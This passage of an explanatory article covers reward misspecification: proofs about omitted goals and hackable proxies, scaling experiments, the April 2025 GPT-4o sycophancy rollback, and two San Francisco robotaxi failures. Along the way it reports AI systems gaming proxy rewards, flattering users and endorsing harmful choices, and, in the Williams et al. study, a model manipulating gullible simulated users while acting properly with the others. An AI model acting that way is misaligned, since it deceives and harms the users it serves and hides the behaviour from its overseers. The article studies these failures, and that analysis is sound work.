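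This requires the agent to recognise and control many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult. It can also have odd results when the world changes by itself. One NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree. If the tree's height is not among the agent's goals, the agent has to keep cutting it back to the same height.

### Updating the goal repeatedly

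The other remedy is for a person to check the state at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the agent could destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x before the first check. In the worst case, the best choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from a left-out attribute only what it needs for the attributes on its list.

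The person then chooses the J attributes with the highest sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is the value that a little more of attribute i would add, divided by the resources it would use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in this proxy also raises the true value, as long as the state stays close enough to where it was at the last check. At (8, 2), for instance, y has the higher sensitivity, so the person should change the agent's goal from x to y. The agent then moves resources back until it reaches (5, 5). The sensitivities are equal there, so the person should stop it.

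The proof requires that the agent change the world slowly compared with the time between checks and not prevent the person from changing its goal. The person must also know the sensitivities, which depend on the true value. Neth and a NeurIPS reviewer both object that someone who knew the true value that well could give it to the agent directly.

Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result than either alone. At each check, the person lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, but this result requires the assumptions of both remedies.

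Neth suggests a less demanding approach, in which the person needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, and stops the agent when they get worse. In the worked example, the person would stop the agent just after (8, 2). The approach works less well if the harm appears late or an unrelated event hides it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a more recent method that also uses feedback to correct a reward. Its main theorem guarantees that the best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well, by the true reward, as a chosen reference policy. This rules out net harm, but it is weaker than a guarantee of reaching the best state.

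### When a proxy cannot be gamed at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average total reward under each reward function. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and switching to a policy with more proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may have the same value for two policies even when the person prefers one of them.

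The main result is that unhackable proxies hardly exist when the agent may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities. In that case, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. The result still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

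The reason is geometric. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If we plot each policy as a point with those frequencies as coordinates, each reward function is an even slope over the points. When two slopes face different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. This is impossible only if the slopes face the same direction, and then both reward functions rank all policies identically.

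The exceptions occur when the agent can choose from only a limited set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, such as the set of all policies that never choose at random. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point.

- A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. No choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another choice.
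- A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth twice as much.

The protection in the first case disappears if the agent can choose at random. An agent that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages 0.5 on both measures. An agent that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the two measures now rank these policies in opposite orders.

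Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts a disagreement even if the agent would never find the policies concerned, and it treats trivial and disastrous losses alike. They note that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues instead count a proxy as hackable only if its best policy does worse than a reference policy. If the reference policy is to change nothing, the worked example fails this test from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

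### Sudden drops as agents grew more capable

Neither theorem predicts when a trained agent's performance will start to fall. Pan and colleagues investigated this in 2022 by training increasingly capable agents on their nine flawed rewards. They varied the number of neural network parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and recorded both the proxy and the true reward.

| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell with larger networks? | Suddenly? |
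|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Cost to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | No |
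| Riverraid | Survive without shooting, instead of scoring points | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Medical risk replaces total cost | Yes | No |

The sudden drops came with a change of strategy, such as leaving the merging car stopped on the ramp. The worked example has no sudden drop because its agent has only one way to raise x. In a richer environment, a more capable agent may find a new way to gain proxy reward, so a steady trend among weaker agents is weak evidence of how stronger agents will behave.

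The insulin case comes closest to a goal simply being left out. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. By this measure, the larger networks' treatment cost more. Whether that is a failure depends on the patient, since many people would pay more for a lower risk.

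Riverraid shows that a flawed reward can also be harmless. The researchers rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, but judged them by the game's score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them points for passing checkpoints. Some agents did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level.

In most cases where the true reward fell, it still correlated well with the proxy reward across individual runs. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each of their three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50.

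These networks were small by recent standards, and one of the trusted models had a single layer of four units. The experiment shows that sudden drops can happen in several kinds of task, but not at what size or level of ability to expect them in a modern system.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines language models that optimize a proxy more strongly during use, without further training. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as this optimization gets stronger. If the true reward rises and then falls, as in the worked example, there is a single best level of optimization, and someone who can measure the true reward can search for that level and stop there.

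The same pattern can arise without any shared resource. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, two with a probability of 0.49 each and one with a probability of 0.02.

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

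If a system produces one output, its average acceptability is 0.74. If it produces four and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average rises to 0.84, because it usually avoids the second output. With a hundred attempts, it nearly always finds the rare third output, and the average falls to 0.47. The harm comes from a misleading score on a rare output, so limits on resources would not explain it.

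*Better Call Reward* (2026) measures the effect of such an omission on a language model for legal reasoning. The reward was based on surface features of the answers and did not penalize declining to commit to a conclusion. In theory, the best policy under such a reward is to stay non-committal, and the trained model learned to do so. Its proxy score rose on every task, but its correctness did not improve. The study is small, with 84 examples held back for testing, but it reproduces the problem on real legal questions.

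In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the concern to very capable agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Random behaviour is fairly safe in their model because causing a catastrophe takes skill. They calculate the minimum number of bits of information about the person's true preferences that a goal must contain to keep such an agent safe. This minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes the agent can bring about.

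The size of this requirement depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the true reward must average at least 0.5 for safety, an unrelated goal would achieve about 0.001, and the agent could bring about any given outcome with an average probability of one in a million. The formula requires only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger figure because they estimate that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, although they argue that relaxing this assumption would not solve the problem.

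They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a goal that contains very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent pursues it weakly enough. Weak optimisation therefore avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it gives up some of what a capable agent could achieve.

Some errors in a reward even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can get stuck on mediocre answers if it produces them much more often than good ones. Giving those mediocre answers too little reward can speed up learning. The proof covers a simplified learner with a single input, though experiments with language models support some of its practical lessons. The result concerns how fast an agent improves, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the outcome it eventually reaches, so the two are compatible.

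### Muraven's case for many competing goals

If leaving out a goal is dangerous, giving an agent many goals might make it safer. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, argues for this from research on human self-control. People have many independent goals that often conflict, and they switch between them when they satisfy one, meet an obstacle or notice something more urgent. Suppressing the other goals also becomes tiring, so people eventually leave even an enjoyable activity for something else. Muraven suggests that an artificial agent built this way would be less likely to pursue any one goal to excess, and that one badly stated goal would have less influence on its behaviour.

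We can extend the worked example to test this. Suppose a person values ten attributes equally, each by the square root of its amount, and has 10 units of resources to divide among them. Giving each attribute one unit produces a true value of 10.

| The agent's goals | True value |
|---|---|
| All ten, correctly weighted | 10 |
| All ten, but one has twice its proper weight | 9.65 |
| Nine of the ten | 9.49 |
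| One of the ten | 3.16 |

Muraven is right in this case, since one mistake among many goals lowers the true value by 5 per cent or less. But the result depends on diminishing returns. If the agent added up the attributes instead of their square roots, doubling one weight would make it put all ten units into that attribute, and the true value would drop to 3.16. Muraven's switching and fatigue could prevent this by making the agent move on to other goals, though the argument rests on an analogy with people and includes no experiment.

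The theorem still holds for the agent with nine goals, which gives the tenth attribute nothing. The loss is small if the person can manage without that attribute, but if it is essential, as in the example with logarithms, the loss has no limit even though the other nine goals are correct. Having many goals therefore protects against an error in one of them, but not against leaving out something essential. Adding a goal can also weaken an existing one that was preventing harm, as happened in the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, when an added training signal weakened another.

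Muraven accepts that such an agent would be easily distracted, less efficient and hard to verify, and that each agent might need its own tests. Trying to change or remove a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail. Muraven sees this resistance to change as partly a strength, but it would rule out updating the goal whenever the agent starts to neglect something important.

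## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward for answers that users liked. It believes that the signal restraining sycophancy was still in the reward but had less influence. This differs from the case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which concerns goals that a reward leaves out.

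### What users saw

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one who said the model endorsed their decision to stop taking medication. Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

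By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI had already stated the right goal in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The specification error was in the rewards used for training.

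### What the update changed

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model before release.

The April adjustments included better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. It has not disclosed what the primary signal measures.

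OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from 29 April, gives a simpler explanation. The company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### A toy calculation with two signals

The following numbers are invented because OpenAI has published none. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user.

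| Answer | Primary signal | User votes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the votes have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer has the higher total once w exceeds one third, although neither answer's score on either signal has changed.

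Training does not simply switch to the answer with the higher total. It usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the idealised version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × e^(β × reward of y)

where β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. The next table assumes that the starting model gives each answer half the time.

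| Weight on votes | Honest total | Flattering total | Flattering answers, β = 10 | Flattering answers, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 31% | 2% |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 73% | 99% |

Flattery increases as the weight rises toward one third, because the honest answer's lead shrinks. Above one third, training makes the model more flattering than it was at the start, and stronger training makes the change larger.

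The same arithmetic shows how two changes can look harmless when tested separately but together make the flattering answer win. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1, and engineers add votes with a weight of 0.3. The honest answer's lead falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.08, so it still wins. A different team tests another signal, such as whether the user keeps chatting, at the same weight. This signal also scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher, so the result is the same. With both signals in the reward, the flattering answer leads by 0.04.

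Weakening the primary signal cannot produce this reversal by itself. If half the total weight went to a signal that scored both answers equally, the honest answer would still score higher overall, by 0.1 instead of 0.2. At β = 10, flattering answers would rise from 12 to 27 per cent, still below the initial 50 per cent. Training can push flattery above its starting level only if some other signal scores it higher than honesty, as OpenAI suspects the votes did.

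### A flawed proxy and an untested restraint

The votes were a proxy for usefulness. People often like an answer because it helped them, but they also like praise, and they usually vote before they find out whether the advice was good. Someone can give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan months before the business fails. This flaw would matter more if votes were the only reward.

Avoiding sycophancy depended on the primary reward signal, which restrained it. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, so engineers could weaken that restraint without any test result getting worse. They did evaluate the model with the changes combined, so their mistake was not simply a failure to test the changes together.

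The two faults need different repairs. If the votes scored the flattering answer no higher than the honest one, the honest answer would win at any weight below 1. Keeping the weight on votes low can also work, but the safe limit varies from question to question. It equals

d / (d + v)

where d is the honest answer's lead on the primary signal and v is the flattering answer's lead on votes. For the business plan, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. If the primary signal favours honesty by only 0.1 in an emotional conversation and the votes still favour flattery by 0.4, the limit falls to one fifth. A model trained with a weight of one quarter could then pass a test on business plans and still learn to flatter people who are upset.

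### Why users approved and some experts did not

OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. It measured votes, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. These measures resembled the new reward and shared much of its weakness, so a model that learned to win votes by flattering people would also do well in the test.

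*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and tried a handful on users. The version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day. The return rate does not show whether people came back because the chatbot was useful or because it praised them.

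Expert testers compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI wanted, and some told the company that the model felt slightly off. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI is less specific in its own account, where it says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company gave good test results more weight than the testers' subjective warnings, and later called this the wrong decision.

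The A/B test may have measured its participants' preferences correctly, despite the public complaints. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the most vocal users hated the update, while the testers had liked it. Both could be true if many people mildly preferred the new answers and a smaller group strongly objected. An average preference also gives little weight to rare cases of serious harm, such as the model encouraging someone to stop taking medication.

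### How far the explanation can be trusted

OpenAI published this explanation a week after completing the release and called it an early assessment. It has not published the model's weights or an ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time and retrains the model. Without an ablation, outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the votes, the memory changes, the fresh data or their combination. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but it also comes from inside the company.

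Two details suggest that the reward for votes does not fully explain the sycophancy. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so some of the behaviour may have come from instructions rather than training. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company kept GG because going back to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG dates from March, so if the reward for votes was new in April, it cannot explain GG's sycophancy.

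The case is therefore good evidence that a model can pass a developer's tests and still behave in a way the developer had explicitly ruled out. It is weaker evidence for the interaction between rewards that OpenAI describes, although that mechanism is plausible and other researchers have studied parts of it.

### Experiments with rewards from users

The closest published parallel is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark an answer with a heart, which they call a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a language model, changing only the weight on this reward and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

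| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed at 0.7. But its share of the total weight fell from 70 per cent to 64 per cent and then 54 per cent. This resembles what OpenAI describes, except that Meta trained each goal on its own set of prompts, so the three rewards did not always compete over the same answer.

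The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when a user typed gibberish. People often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to say goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest giving credit for Love reactions only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that they could not make up for an unhelpful answer.

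Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users, but only about one answer in a thousand received a heart, so the 9.7 per cent increase is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but they found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It would therefore have offered little protection against false answers that pleased users.

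The same study helps explain how A/B tests can mislead. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions from real users. The reward model therefore predicted users' clicks very well, and a live test that counted clicks would have confirmed its predictions without showing whether the answers were correct.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the ChatGPT update, describes a small language model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In conversations modelled on therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when the user wanted approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward such answers, it learned to recognise those users and behaved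 properly with the others. An A/B test that averaged over all users could easily miss this.

The researchers had made these users easier to recognise by writing signs of gullibility into their descriptions, and the votes came from another language model. The results therefore show that training on votes can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens with real people. Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests, so running such a test before release would not necessarily catch the problem.

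### How strongly people prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, which score answers by predicting how people would rate them. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

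They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This matches the toy calculation, in which stronger training increases flattery only when the total reward favours it.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the toy example with equal weights, the penalty would be 0.1, which is how much higher the flattering answer scores. This would only return flattery to its starting level of 50 per cent, and it requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty.

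*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, finds less reason to blame human preferences. It examined three collections of human judgements for a tendency to choose the more agreeable of two answers. In the collection with the strongest tendency, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

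But the averages hide some large differences. The 8.6-point gap comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, so it is the collection most like ChatGPT's votes. When these users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points. A small preference can also have a large effect after strong training, as the toy calculation shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these judgements, so their findings do not show how much sycophancy such training would produce.

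In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small model with a language model as the judge. The judge's instructions promoted values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Another language model wrote the instructions. Its task didn't mention sycophancy, but its instructions for supportiveness still rewarded answers that validated the user's views. Models trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained to favour the opposite values. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to about 3 after 1,000. Training on randomly chosen values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

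Their largest effect came from adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, with no training. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update. OpenAI had said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. These results give OpenAI's suspicion some support, although the profiles described invented people and contained more useful detail than a real chatbot's memory might.

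### Changes to OpenAI's release tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on expert judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. Georgetown Law pointed out that, by July 2025, the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

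OpenAI reported its first measurements of sycophancy in August 2025, in the *GPT-5 System Card*. It also reported scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

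The reward now includes an explicit term that discourages sycophancy, so engineers can measure whether another change has weakened that restraint. But the sycophancy score is also a proxy, so if OpenAI used similar scoring in training and in the tests, a model could have learned to avoid what the scoring detects while staying sycophantic in subtler ways.

OpenAI has since extended its tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance on the chatbot for the version launched in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* described an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, though it covers misbehaviour in general. GPT-4o remained available until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model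 for sycophancy at that time.

OpenAI still has commercial reasons to please users. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

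## Two robotaxi failures in San Francisco

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, has to protect people and avoid blocking the road. The same behavior usually serves both goals, but in two incidents in San Francisco, cars served one at the expense of the other. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, drove on after a collision while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it. In December 2025 cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked the road by standing still at traffic lights that had lost power. Both companies' cars were following rules that normally worked. As with the ChatGPT update, most of the evidence comes from the companies.

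### The Cruise collision, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side when their traffic light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing the road ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

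Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) gave the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a short account. Cruise (2024) published a review it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering annex by the consultancy Exponent. The times in the table come from the annex and count from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | What happened | What the software registered |
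|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the road | It soon predicts that she will cross the car's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h; the Cruise car is doing 28 km/h | It predicts that neither will enter its path |
| −0.78 | She lands about 6.5 m in front of the car, which is doing 30 km/h | It tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | The car, now at 31 km/h, begins to brake and steer right | Something unidentified occupies the space ahead |
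| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h | A side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | The anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops | It is not yet in an acceptable stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car moves off, dragging her at up to 12 km/h | It is pulling out of traffic |
| 5.8 | The car begins to stop again | One wheel is turning out of step with the others |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 m further on | |

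Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. Human drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a person would probably have hit her too. Exponent also says in its summary that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its braking calculation, which leaves more than two seconds between that collision and the last moment the car could have braked in time.

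*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis of the same documents, argues that the car had enough warning. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision. The planning software checked whether either would get in the car's way, but not whether they might collide with each other.

### Why the car moved off again

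Cruise designed its cars to limit both danger and disruption after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The Cruise recall report explains that the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

Clearing the lane is usually a safe goal, because other drivers may hit a car stopped in traffic. Engineers call the stable, stopped state that the car tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this condition, despite its name, does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Driving to the kerb is safe only if nobody is under the car or in front of it.

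The software did not check this directly. It chose its response partly from the location of the impact, which it inferred from the objects it had been tracking just before. By then, the only part of the pedestrian in view of the lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, was her raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but for a side impact it directed the car to stop in the outermost lane.

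The car was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabeled the lane's outer edge, so the software did not accept the position. It started the car moving again about a twentieth of a second after the car stopped.

The goal of protecting the pedestrian was supposed to limit the goal of clearing the lane. That limit depended on the car correctly judging the kind of collision, so a wrong judgement removed it even though the car's goals and priorities stayed the same. Many of the published driving rewards instead gave collisions too little weight. Even a car that put the pedestrian's safety above everything else could still have dragged her if its software had wrongly judged that she was beside it.

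### Separating the perception error from the specification error

Exponent calls the misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the second movement, and the map error a contributing factor. Both errors left the software with false information about the world. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

When choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. It therefore acted as though it had hit someone, and its rules still allowed it to drive on, so the second movement was not caused by a failure to recognise the object as a pedestrian.

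A car that moves when it should stay put may drag a person, while staying put unnecessarily only blocks a lane for a while. This difference is a reason to doubt the rules, even though they would have produced an emergency stop if the location had been correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking the lane does 1 unit of harm and dragging someone does 1,000. Moving does less expected harm only if the chance that the person is in the way is below one in 1,000. When a car has just hit a person and its software has lost track of where they are, the software could rarely establish that the chance is that low.

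By this reasoning, the rules were also misspecified, because they used the side of the impact as a proxy for whether the way was clear instead of requiring the car to check directly before moving. Koopman recommends that a car locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it, and wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. A short wait would have given them a chance to intervene despite both perception errors.

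The software had not detected that the car was dragging the pedestrian. The car eventually stopped because her body made one of its wheels turn out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Outsiders cannot tell exactly how Cruise had written its rules, because the published annex redacts much of the section on responses to collisions. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible. The reports also contain mistakes. For example, the annex gives two different times for when the Nissan's brake lights came on, one 0.1 seconds after it struck the pedestrian and the other 0.1 seconds after she separated from it, which was 1.7 seconds later.

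### The recall and the end of Cruise's service

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the response. According to Cruise's recall report, a car with the update would have stayed still in the October collision. The report does not specify whether the update locates impacts more accurately or makes the car less likely to move after a collision. Only the second change would protect a pedestrian if the software again located the impact incorrectly.

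Cruise described the circumstances as rare, and spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out whether and when the problem could recur. By its count, the October collision caused its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But NHTSA opened an investigation based on two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, and noted two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. These events are too few to give a reliable rate.

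California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had played or tried to play the full video for officials but had not pointed out the dragging, and that connection problems had probably disrupted the video in several meetings. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), supervised driving restarted in May 2024. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

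### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars.

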